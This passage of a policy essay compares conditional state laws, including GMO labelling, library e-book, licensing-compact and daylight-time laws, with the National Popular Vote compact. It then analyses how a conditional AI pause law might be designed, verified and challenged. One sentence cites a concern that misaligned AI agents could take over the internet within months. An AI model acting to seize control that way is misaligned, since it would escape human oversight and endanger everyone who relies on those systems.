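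The population condition was harder to meet. Excluding Connecticut, New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, the northeast had only 10,870,768 people, according to Nutritional Outlook's *Connecticut and Maine's GMO-labeling bills are dormant until other states join in*. With New Jersey, the total would still have been about 340,000 short, so Connecticut's law could not take effect without New York or Pennsylvania.

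*An Act To Protect Maine Food Consumers' Right To Know* would take effect 30 days after Maine's agriculture commissioner certified that at least five contiguous states, including Maine, had adopted mandatory labelling. Companies would then have 18 months to comply. If the commissioner did not certify this before January 1, 2018, the act would be repealed automatically.

Maine's original GMO labelling bill would have taken effect once any five other states, or any group of states with at least 20 million people, adopted labelling laws, according to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Maine House Approves GMO Labeling Bill Amendment*. California could have met the population condition alone. Maine's House voted 141–4 for an amended version that required five contiguous states, including Maine. This reduced the number of other states needed to four, but New Hampshire had to be one of them because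 it is the only state that borders Maine. New Hampshire's House rejected a labelling bill in January 2014, the same month Maine's governor signed the law.

Vermont's governor signed a law in May 2014 that required labels on genetically engineered food from July 1, 2016, whatever other states did. The legislature expected a lawsuit and created a fund to help pay for the defense. Food industry groups sued within weeks, but in April 2015 a federal judge refused to block the law. In early 2016, General Mills, Mars and other large companies announced that they would label their products nationwide, because separate packaging for a state of about 626,000 people was impractical.

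On July 29, 2016, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed an act of Congress that required companies across the country to disclose genetically modified ingredients and barred states from imposing their own labelling rules. The federal rule was weaker because it let companies print a code for shoppers to scan instead of a written disclosure.

Vermont's law put labels on packages across the country and helped push Congress to pass a national requirement, though not the one Vermont wanted. The Connecticut and Maine laws produced no labels. By July 2016, Connecticut had two of the four other states it needed, Maine and Vermont, and neither borders it. Maine's law "never took effect", according to an official note in the Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 22, Chapter 565. Genetically Engineered Products*, and the automatic repeal removed it in 2018. Supporters had tried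 to save it with a bill to drop both the condition and the expiry date, the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Amend Maine's Genetically Modified Food Products Labeling Law*, but the bill did not pass.

The two dormant laws may still have encouraged other states. At a ceremonial signing in December 2013, Connecticut's governor, Dannel Malloy, spoke of "catalyzing other states to take similar action" (Connecticut governor's office, *Law Gives Consumers the Right to Know What's in Their Food*, 2013). Vermont acted five months later but chose not to copy the condition.

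Opponents of the law also liked the condition. Lobbyists led by the seed company Monsanto and a biotechnology trade association helped persuade Connecticut's legislators to add it, according to International Business Times' *‘Army of Lobbyists’ Led By Monsanto Helped Neuter GMO Labeling Law*. The article is openly hostile to the lobbyists, but the population figures support its account, because opponents who wanted the law never to take effect had much more reason to make it depend on New York or Pennsylvania than supporters who wanted other states to join Connecticut.

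### Library e-books

Libraries mostly rent e-books. A licence can cost up to ten times the consumer price and expire after two years or 26 loans, according to a Connecticut Library Consortium statement in *After Rhode Island Victory, Connecticut Libraries Call on More States* (Price, 2026). In Rhode Island, a licence costs libraries $73 on average and serves one reader at a time, according to the state General Assembly's *Assembly passes bill to help libraries provide audio books, e-books* (2026).

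Maryland acted alone in 2021, passing a law that required publishers that sold e-books to the public to offer them to libraries on reasonable terms. A federal court blocked the law in February 2022, less than two months after it took effect, and ruled in June that federal copyright law overrode it.

Connecticut's 2025 law restricts the contracts that publicly funded libraries may sign, rather than telling publishers what to sell, and takes effect only if other states act. Supporters drew a comparison with Maryland in infoDOCKET's *Connecticut Libraries Applaud State House and Senate Passage of E-Book Legislation* (2025), saying the delay "limits legal exposure and signals a coordinated national approach". The delay also has a commercial purpose. During Rhode Island's later debate, publishing interests warned that publishers might stop selling digital books to the state's libraries, a threat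 that is easier to carry out against one small state than against several large ones.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Prohibiting Libraries From Agreeing to Certain Terms* (2025) restricts library contracts only if one or more other states, with a combined population of at least 7 million by the latest census, enact a "substantially similar law". The Secretary of the State decides whether that has happened, in consultation with the State Librarian, who must check at least every three months. From the 60th day after the Secretary decides that it has, libraries may not sign or renew a contract that limits both the number of loans and the loan period, among other terms. The law has no expiry date.

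One large state would be enough to meet Connecticut's threshold. Massachusetts had 7,029,917 people in the 2020 census, barely above the threshold, and New Jersey and Illinois had more. So far only two small jurisdictions have followed Connecticut, and both added their own conditions. The District of Columbia's law waits for 10 states with at least 50 million residents (D.C. Council, 2026). Rhode Island's became law without the governor's signature in June 2026 (Castro, 2026) and waits for four other states with at least 10 million. Even if the District counts as a state, the two have about 1.8 million people combined, roughly a quarter of what Connecticut's law requires.

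That could change soon. According to Albanese (2026) in *The Queue*, the Illinois House passed an e-book bill 99–0 in April, and the bill is awaiting legal review in the state Senate. In New Jersey, an Assembly committee approved a bill in October, and a Senate committee was due to consider it on November 30. A new group backed by Penguin Random House, Macmillan and Sourcebooks has registered to lobby in both states. Publishers would probably fight these bills anyway, but Connecticut's condition gives them another reason to, because defeating a bill in a large state also keeps Connecticut's law from taking effect.

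### When conditional laws wait for each other

The three e-book laws have a problem that the national compact avoids. Connecticut counts any similar law that another state has "enacted". Suppose New Jersey passed a law that waits for ten other states. If Connecticut's officials judged it similar enough, Connecticut's restrictions would take effect before New Jersey's did. Connecticut, with 3.6 million people, would then face the publishers alone, which its condition was meant to prevent.

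Rhode Island's wording carries the opposite risk. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Commercial Law* (2026) requires the attorney general to publish notice that four other states have enacted laws with "enforceable limitations" on e-book contracts. A law that has not yet taken effect may not count, since nobody can enforce it. If it does not, and other states copy the wording, each state could wait for the others indefinitely, even after every legislature that wanted the law had passed it.

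No member of the compact can end up acting alone, and none has to wait for another to go first, because all members enact the same text with the same threshold, and each counts towards that threshold while its law is still dormant.

One advantage of different thresholds is that states can start in stages. If New Jersey and Illinois both passed laws without conditions, Connecticut's would take effect. Rhode Island would then have three of the four states it needs, and a fourth of any size would be enough because those three already have over 25 million people. The District would still need several others. Cautious governments can join without holding up bolder ones, but the first to start must accept that the rest may never follow.

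The e-book laws also have an official decide whether the condition has been met. That can prevent confusion over which laws count, but an attorney general who dislikes Rhode Island's law could be slow to publish the notice. The compact has no such official, so its opponents would have to go to court.

### Licences that cross state lines

Occupational licensing compacts have the best record of any laws of this kind. Each state issues its own licences to doctors, nurses and many other workers, so a psychologist licensed in Arizona normally needs another licence to treat a patient in Utah. The compacts make it easier for someone licensed in one member state to work in the others. Each takes effect once a fixed number of states have enacted it.

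| Profession | States needed | First state enacted it | Threshold met | Began operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 7 | 2015 | May 2015 | April 2017 |
| Physical therapists | 10 | 2016 | April 2017 | July 2018 |
| Nurses (revised compact) | 26 | 2016 | July 2017 | January 2018 |
| Psychologists | 7 | 2016 | April 2019 | July 2020 |

All four reached their thresholds in about three years or less. The nurses' compact needed the most states but reached its threshold faster than the psychologists' compact. It had a head start because it replaced an older agreement that about half the states already belonged to.

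The revised nurses' compact also had an unusual deadline. It would take effect when 26 states had enacted it or on December 31, 2018, whichever came first. States that signed early knew the compact would eventually take effect, and states that held out could not stop it. Such a deadline works only if a smaller group of states can still use the agreement. The popular vote compact's members could not safely do so with, say, 150 electoral votes. Maine's labelling law used a date for the opposite purpose, to cancel the law if too few states had joined.

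After the licensing compacts reached their thresholds, members took between six months and two years to set up commissions, write rules and connect their records before the compacts could operate. The popular vote compact has no commission to create, but this history supports Vikram Amar's view that states would need more than a year to get ready.

Licensing compacts spread easily, in part because even two states can benefit from recognising each other's licences. Their thresholds mainly ensure enough members to support a shared administration. Most of the benefits also go only to members. If Oregon joins and California does not, California's therapists get no easier access to patients in Oregon, so California has a reason to join. The popular vote compact offers no such incentive, because it would also count votes from non-member states.

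That design does not guarantee success, though. The first version of a compact for nurse practitioners and other advanced practice nurses, from 2015, needed ten states to take effect, and only three enacted it. Its sponsors rewrote it in 2020 and lowered the threshold to seven, but states then had to pass the new text, and only four had done so by the end of 2023. The lower threshold did not make up for opposition from nurse practitioners, whom the compact was supposed to help. Their main national association objected partly because nurses needed 2,080 hours of practice before they could use the compact.

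### Clocks that wait for Congress

Some states have passed laws to keep daylight saving time all year, but federal law doesn't allow it. The Uniform Time Act of 1966 lets a state stop changing its clocks only by staying on standard time, as most of Arizona does. Florida's 2018 law therefore takes effect only if Congress changes the rule.

Other states' laws on permanent daylight time also depend on their neighbours. Oregon's 2019 law requires California and Washington to make the same change, and Delaware's, from the same year, requires Maryland, New Jersey and Pennsylvania to do so. If one state changed alone, commuters and broadcasters would have to deal with a time difference at the state line for part of the year. Even if the neighbours agree, Congress must also allow the change. The US Senate passed a bill to do this in March 2022, but the House never voted on it, and none of the state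 laws had taken effect by the end of 2024.

### What the comparison supports

The table includes Vermont and Maryland, which acted without waiting, because they show what the conditional laws were trying to improve on.

| Law | Condition | Outcome | Could a few states benefit alone? | Federal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut food labels, 2013 | Four other states, one bordering; over 20 million people in the northeast | Never took effect; displaced after three years | Yes, judging by Vermont | Congress displaced it |
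| Maine food labels, 2014 | Five contiguous states, including Maine, by 2018 | Never took effect; repealed after four years | Yes, judging by Vermont | Congress displaced it |
| Vermont food labels, 2014 | None | In force for four weeks; companies labelled nationwide | Yes | Congress replaced it with a weaker national rule |
| Maryland e-books, 2021 | None | Blocked within two months of taking effect | Unclear | Federal court struck it down |
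| Connecticut e-books, 2025 | Other states with 7 million people | Dormant after 18 months | Doubtful, if publishers can stop selling | None yet |
| Four licensing compacts, from 2015 | 7 to 26 states | All reached their thresholds within about three years | Yes | Federal grants helped some of them |
| Permanent daylight time, from 2018 | Congress, and in some states neighbours | None active by the end of 2024 | Yes, with some disruption | Senate passed a bill in 2022; House did not vote |
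| National Popular Vote compact, from 2007 | 270 electoral votes | 222 after 19 years | Very little | None yet |

These laws differ so much that counting successes and failures would be misleading. The licensing compacts had modest aims, bipartisan support and help from professional bodies. The food and e-book laws threatened large industries, and the popular vote compact threatens what many Republicans see as their party's advantage. Legislators are also more likely to add a condition when a bill is controversial, so controversy may partly explain the poor record of conditional laws.

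Still, the food labels come close to a direct comparison, since three New England states passed similar laws within a year. Vermont's success shows that a small state can get results by acting alone. It succeeded because companies found it easier to change every package than to make separate ones for Vermont. An e-book publisher can more easily refuse a contract with one state's libraries. Waiting for other states therefore makes more sense when the companies a law regulates could easily withdraw from a single state.

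The size of a threshold matters less than which states can block it. Twenty-six states joined the nurses' compact in under two years, while Maine's law needed only four other states but depended on New Hampshire. Connecticut's e-book law is better designed in this respect than its labelling law, because any of several large states could activate the e-book law. The popular vote compact is in between. Many combinations of states could reach 270 electoral votes in theory, but after the 2026 elections nearly all the realistic ones include Pennsylvania and Michigan.

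The 2016 act of Congress displaced Connecticut's and Maine's labelling laws along with Vermont's, even though the first two were still waiting for other states and had not yet required any labels. Vermont's law had at least changed what companies printed by then.

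## What a conditional AI pause law could and could not take from the compact

As of early December 2026, no known AI bill worked like the compact, with a pause that would begin once enough other jurisdictions had adopted the same bill. Legislators had proposed pausing AI development, and company leaders had said they would slow down if their rivals did.

### What lawmakers and companies have proposed

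On September 3, 2026, five legislators from California, Illinois and New York called for a coordinated slowdown in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They asked the leading AI developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The developers would negotiate it among themselves, and third parties would be able to verify compliance. The legislators addressed companies rather than other states because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They set no threshold and promised no bill of their own, though they said the framework should not replace government action.

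The signatories had sponsored the three main state laws on frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the first to require outside safety audits, according to Sen. Scott Wiener's office in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. These laws all require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains, but none of them orders a pause.

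These laws also spread without any trigger. New York aligned its bill with California's law a few months after California enacted it, and Illinois followed in 2026, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. New York had no need to wait for other states because a developer that already publishes a safety framework for California can do the same for New York at little extra cost, whereas a pause would cost developers far more.

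The three laws do contain a different kind of condition. Each lets developers meet some of its requirements by following a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). If Congress creates such a standard, the legislatures will not have to vote again. So states are already willing to make AI rules depend on future federal action.

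In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on the same day as the state legislators' call. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models, according to the senator's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States would seek agreements with other countries, but its pause would not depend on them.

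Sanders's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would similarly stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without protective AI laws. The export restrictions would give other countries a reason to act, which the compact does not give to states outside it.

The closest thing to a conditional pledge comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expects it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would join it.

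These statements are weaker than an assurance contract. Anthropic did not say which developers would have to stop, and "we expect" is not a promise. Its statement also depends on verification systems that nobody has built yet.

On September 12 the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI's chief executive suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). But the companies' proposals depend on cooperation with each other and some government regulation. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles.

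Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic would take the first alone, by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The second requires companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and the third requires cooperation with authoritarian governments. Amodei wanted a slower pace but in November called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier statement, unless Amodei thinks its conditions will never be met. A company can qualify such a statement whenever it likes, whereas a legislature would have to repeal a law.

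### An illustrative statute

A legislature that wanted to turn such a statement into law could borrow much of the compact's structure. A simple version might read:

1. While this Act is active, no developer may train a model here using more than a stated amount of computing.
2. The Act becomes active 30 days after jurisdictions with at least 80% of frontier computing power have enacted it in substantially the same form. An enacted law counts even while it is dormant.
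3. An independent body publishes each jurisdiction's share once a year and announces when the members have reached 80%.
4. A member may leave on six months' notice. It may lift the limit at once if the independent body finds that another member is not enforcing it.
5. The limit ends after two years unless the members renew it.

"Frontier computing power" here means the specialised chips that developers use to train the most capable models. The second clause comes almost directly from the compact and avoids the mismatched conditions of the e-book laws.

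Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who settles disputes. The compact is a useful model only for the trigger. Its supporters want a national vote to last, so its text has no equivalent of a clause saying what lifts a pause. It also doesn't need an independent body to settle disputes about the trigger, because each state's number of electoral votes is public.

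Nobody has an equally settled figure for computing power. The drafters would have to decide whether a jurisdiction's share means the chips on its territory or all the chips its companies control. A California company might train its models in Texas or abroad, so the choice could change which jurisdictions count towards the threshold. Inspectors would find it easier to count chips by location, but a company could then move its training to avoid the law.

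### Who could block it

Suppose, as an invented example, that five parties hold 45%, 20%, 15%, 12% and 8% of frontier computing power. If one party stays out, the others together hold 100% minus its share. Any party whose share exceeds 100% minus the threshold therefore has a veto, because the others cannot reach the threshold without it.

| Threshold | Parties that can each block activation | Largest share that could stay outside |
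|---|---|---|
| 51% | None | 47% |
| 80% | 45% | 20% |
| 90% | 45%, 20%, 15% and 12% | 8% |
| 100% | All five | 0% |

At a threshold of 80%, the party with 20% cannot block the law, because the other four together hold exactly 80%. Raising the threshold to 90% would leave much less computing power uncovered, but four parties could block the law instead of one.

The compact largely avoids this tradeoff because a bare majority of electoral votes decides an election. A single state could block the compact only if it had more than 268 votes, and California has the most, with 54.

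When one party refuses to join, though, others can gain a veto. If the party with 8% will never join, the willing parties hold 92%, only 12 points more than a threshold of 80% requires. The parties with 20% and 15% can now block the law too, although the one with 12% cannot. Pennsylvania and Michigan can each block the compact in this way, since its members and the five new Democratic states have only 13 electoral votes to spare.

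A party with a veto can demand concessions, and opponents can concentrate their lobbying on it. It may also be the party with the most to lose. California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies, according to the technology-industry site Built In, so a pause would put more jobs and tax revenue at risk there than in most states. Its position resembles that of a swing state deciding whether to give up its campaign visits.

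A state with no AI industry would give up almost nothing by joining. If the threshold counted states, a group of such states could activate the law without slowing any AI development. The threshold can prevent this by counting computing power, as the compact does with electoral votes.

An international version could name the countries that must join. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai concluded from Anthropic's conditions that a pause would need both the United States and China. A law that named both would make it explicit that either could block the pause. But if the deal depends on two governments, they could negotiate a treaty directly, and a threshold would add little.

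### Outsiders can keep training

Once the compact's members hold 270 electoral votes, they can decide the election whatever the other states do. A pause has no comparable threshold. If members with 80% of computing power pause, developers with the remaining 20% can still train more capable models. Even 5% could matter if a capable and careless developer controlled it.

The reward for staying out is also much larger. In the lake example, the fifth town saved only the cost of stopping its own pollution. A developer outside a pause could take the lead in AI, and each rival that stopped would make that more likely. Anthropic warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A partial pause could therefore be worse than none, whereas a dormant or failed compact just leaves the old election rules in place.

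Supporters of a pause can reply that frontier AI development is unusually concentrated. The compact has needed 18 legislatures and the District of Columbia to reach 222 electoral votes, but if four companies do most frontier work, the few governments with authority over them could stop most of it. This is a good reply to the worry about numbers, but concentration also gives each of those governments more power to block a pause by refusing to join.

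The members could also limit the pause to the length of their lead. If the nearest outsider is 12 months behind and keeps its previous pace, the members can stop for up to 12 months before it catches up. But the outsider might speed up, for example by hiring researchers whose employers have paused or by renting the members' idle chips. In the example, outsiders with 20% of all computing power would have five times as much if they could rent the rest. A pause law would have to restrict such rentals as well as training.

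Members could also try to reward joining, as the licensing compacts do. A group of countries that controlled the supply of advanced chips could reserve them for countries that joined the pause. But American states cannot run their own export controls, so they would need the federal government to offer the most obvious reward.

A rival outside the agreement could even end the pause by buying chips. If members hold 80 of every 100 chips and buy no more, while outsiders increase theirs from 20 to 22, the members' share falls to 78.4%. Under the compact's rule for a lost majority, the law would then go dormant, and developers in member jurisdictions could start training again. This rule would protect members from having to stay paused while others overtake them.

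The compact's July 20 test suggests a partial solution. If the independent body measured shares only once a year, a small change would not end the pause immediately. The drafters could also set a lower threshold for continuing the pause, say 70%, than for starting it.

### Training is easier to hide than votes

The compact's members can check each other's compliance from public certificates, and they need to do so only once every four years. A pause would require continuous checks on activity that companies normally keep secret.

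Anthropic wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Training runs use general-purpose equipment, and a developer that quietly continued training during a pause could gain the lead. Governments have built ways to verify other agreements, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, but the equipment and trust took decades to develop. The Council on Foreign Relations described Anthropic's proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

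Inspectors would also have relatively few sites to watch, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. Amodei's plan to put evaluators inside each company would go further, giving them access much like an employee's. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

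These measures would work best on companies that cooperate. An evaluator at Anthropic cannot report on a secret government project elsewhere. Counting chips would also not catch every advance, because researchers can find ways to train a better model with the same amount of computing.

A pause law could not rely only on counting enacted laws, as the compact does, because a government could pass the law to help reach the threshold and then not enforce it. But if each member waited to see the others pause first, none would pause. Rhode Island's e-book law risks a similar deadlock.

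One way around this is to activate the law in two stages. Once jurisdictions with 50% of computing power had joined, they would admit inspectors but continue training. The pause would begin once members held 80% and the inspectors confirmed that they had access everywhere. In the example, the parties with 45% and 8% could together start the first stage. Inspections cost much less than a pause, and they would be useful even if the pause never began.

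The law would also have to deal with cheating during the pause. The compact does not release its members when one breaks its promise, which may be tolerable when the courts can act before the electors vote. But few governments would agree to keep their developers paused while a rival trained in secret. The fourth clause of the illustrative statute lets members lift the limit after a breach, but then a false accusation could end the arrangement. The independent body would need good evidence and the confidence of governments that distrust each other, and the compact provides no model for either.

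### What happens during the wait

The United States has held five presidential elections since Maryland joined the compact in 2007. The wait mattered in 2016, when the compact would have changed the winner, but a national vote would still work about as well in 2028 as it would have in 2008.

AI will change while legislatures wait for each other. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the length of software tasks these systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. If the first state passed a pause law in January 2027 and the law reached its threshold in July 2028, that length would double four and a half times in between if the trend continued. AI could then complete tasks about 23 times as long when the law took effect. The compact's campaign has roughly the same 18 months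 to win over a few more states.

Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The revised nurses' compact reached its threshold in under two years, and on that timetable even a law that spread as fast would come too late.

A long wait could also make the law's text obsolete. The compact has never needed new wording, but a limit on computing that seemed strict in 2027 might be meaningless by 2030. If members had to enact a new version, the count of members would start again from zero, as it did for the compact for advanced practice nurses. It would be better to let the independent body update the limit under rules in the original text.

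Developers might even speed up their work as the threshold approached. A developer that expected a pause in six months would have a reason to finish its largest training run first. Campaigns could not respond to the compact in a similar way by rushing to hold an election under the old rules.

Supporters could answer that a dormant law does not cause the delay. If the alternative is no pause law at all, having one already enacted can only save time. The compact's history somewhat supports this argument, since the five states that joined in 2018 and 2019 had considered the bill years earlier. A serious AI accident might prompt legislatures to act much faster, and an already agreed text would help them.

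That answer is weaker if the conditional law displaces stronger safety rules that would apply immediately. Legislators could take credit for voting for a pause that might never begin and then see less need to pass those rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, pointed out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks of frontier AI. A state could pass such a requirement without waiting for anyone else.

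A better design would make only the pause conditional. Inspections, audits and incident reports could begin on a fixed date, as California's and New York's existing rules did, regardless of what other states do. The revised nurses' compact, which had a guaranteed start date, is a useful precedent. An expiry date like the one in Maine's food labelling law would be a poor choice if the danger was still growing.

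### Why a law may be safer than an agreement between companies

A pause law would avoid an antitrust risk in the framework that the state legislators asked for in September. Competing companies that agree among themselves to stop developing products may break antitrust law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause could fall into that category. Firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement.

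Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, the legal risk is small, but companies have little assurance that others will follow. A formal agreement gives more assurance but carries the greatest legal risk. The companies could instead sign separate contracts with a shared auditor. This arrangement would be easier to defend, but a court might still see coordination, because one company's failed test would halt its competitors' work.

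A safety motive might not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the risk is a catastrophe that would mostly hurt third parties. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

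In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether existing law already lets competitors cooperate on safety or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance.

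A company that stops because a law requires it to is not conspiring with anyone. Felstead makes this point about an act of Congress, calling it the cleanest solution but unlikely in the near term. A state law could have a similar effect. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that limited how many raisins growers could sell, because the Sherman Act restrains private parties and not the states. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that states can use this exemption to let AI companies coordinate on safety.

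However, a state cannot protect companies just by giving them permission to break the Sherman Act, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq about a different California law. It has to run a genuine regulatory programme. Since *Midcal*, a 1980 case about wine prices, the Supreme Court has required the state to have a clearly stated policy of replacing competition and to actively supervise the companies' conduct. A bill that simply declared the companies' pacing framework legal would probably fail. It would have a much better chance if it told a state agency to approve the framework's terms, monitor compliance and change the terms when necessary.

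The illustrative statute should be safer still, because the legislature sets the limit and the companies have nothing to negotiate. Companies could generally lobby for it together, since the courts protect joint efforts to influence legislation. But they could not safely agree to slow down before the law's threshold was met.

### Foreign governments and trade between states

An American state that wanted its pause to depend on China would face further constitutional limits. States may not make treaties at all, and under the Compact Clause they need Congress's consent for agreements with foreign powers as well as with each other.

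A state could reduce this risk by making no promise to anyone abroad. Its law could treat foreign legislation as a fact, as the Amars' original plan treated other states' election laws. A fixed notice period for withdrawal would give other governments the most assurance, but it could also cause the most legal trouble because it would make the arrangement look more like an agreement.

The first Trump administration sued California in 2019 for linking its carbon emissions market to Quebec's. A federal trial court rejected the Treaty Clause and Compact Clause claims in 2020, and the foreign affairs claim later that year. The rulings help supporters of a pause law, but they come from only one trial court, and frontier AI has a much closer connection to national security than carbon trading does.

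Courts have also struck down state laws that interfere with foreign policy, even when no agreement was involved. In *Clark v. Allen* (1947), the Supreme Court let California make a foreigner's right to inherit depend on whether their country gave Americans the same right. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), it rejected the way Oregon applied a similar law, because state judges had begun to assess how communist governments behaved in practice.

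By that reasoning, California could probably check whether China had enacted a pause. It would have a weaker case for letting a state official decide whether China was enforcing the pause, which is what members would most need to know. The law could rely instead on a finding by the federal government or international inspectors.

A president could object as well. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, ruling 5–4 that it conflicted with the president's diplomacy. A president who wanted American companies to stay ahead of China could make a similar argument against a state pause. But the federal policy in that case rested partly on agreements with other governments, and courts might give less weight to a general wish to stay ahead.

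Interstate commerce raises a different difficulty. The Constitution gives Congress power to regulate it, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against it or burden it excessively. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that many state AI bills risk breaking this rule because their costs extend well beyond the state's borders and far outweigh the local benefits.

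The courts may be more lenient than that suggests. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. A state could likewise ban the sale of any model trained in breach of the pause, wherever the training took place. A law punishing the out-of-state training itself would be harder to defend.

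States would have less freedom to pressure outsiders. Mississippi barred milk from Louisiana because Louisiana had not signed an agreement to accept Mississippi's milk. The Supreme Court struck that rule down in *Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co. v. Cottrell* (1976). A pause law that banned models because their home state had not joined would have the same defect. A state's pause law would have to apply one standard to all models, unless Congress allowed something stricter.

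### Federal preemption

Article II gives the compact some protection from Congress, but the Constitution gives states no comparable power over AI. An ordinary act of Congress could override a pause law even while it was dormant, as happened to the food labelling laws in Connecticut and Maine.

The Trump administration has already tried to stop state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 called for one "minimally burdensome national standard", and in January the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and these moves did not obviously deter the states. Fortune (2026) reported in June that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that some of the sponsors were Republicans.

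Congress is the greater threat. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would stop states for three years from regulating how developers build AI, while letting them regulate how people use it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, large developers would have to meet new federal requirements. The draft would block a state limit on training, because such a limit regulates how developers build AI. Because the draft has a Democratic sponsor, the change of control in Congress in January 2027 may not end the effort.

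The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed cases in which Congress overrode state technology laws and found three main motives. Congress wanted to prevent conflicting rules from dividing a national industry, to stop individual states from imposing their preferences on the whole country, and to use federal expertise, especially on national security.

A conditional pause law has a partial answer to the first two. Its members would all have the same text, and no single state could activate it unless that state held most of the country's computing power and the threshold was low. It has no good answer to the third. OpenAI argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems because no state can fully match its expertise, resources and access. Deciding whether a foreign rival has really stopped training would depend even more on federal intelligence agencies.

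State laws can still influence what Congress does. OpenAI says the similar laws in several large states should make it easier to create a single national system, if Congress builds on them. A dormant pause law in California and New York could give Congress a text to adopt. It could also alarm the industry enough to make preemption its priority. Opponents would have until the law reached its threshold to get a preemption bill through Congress.
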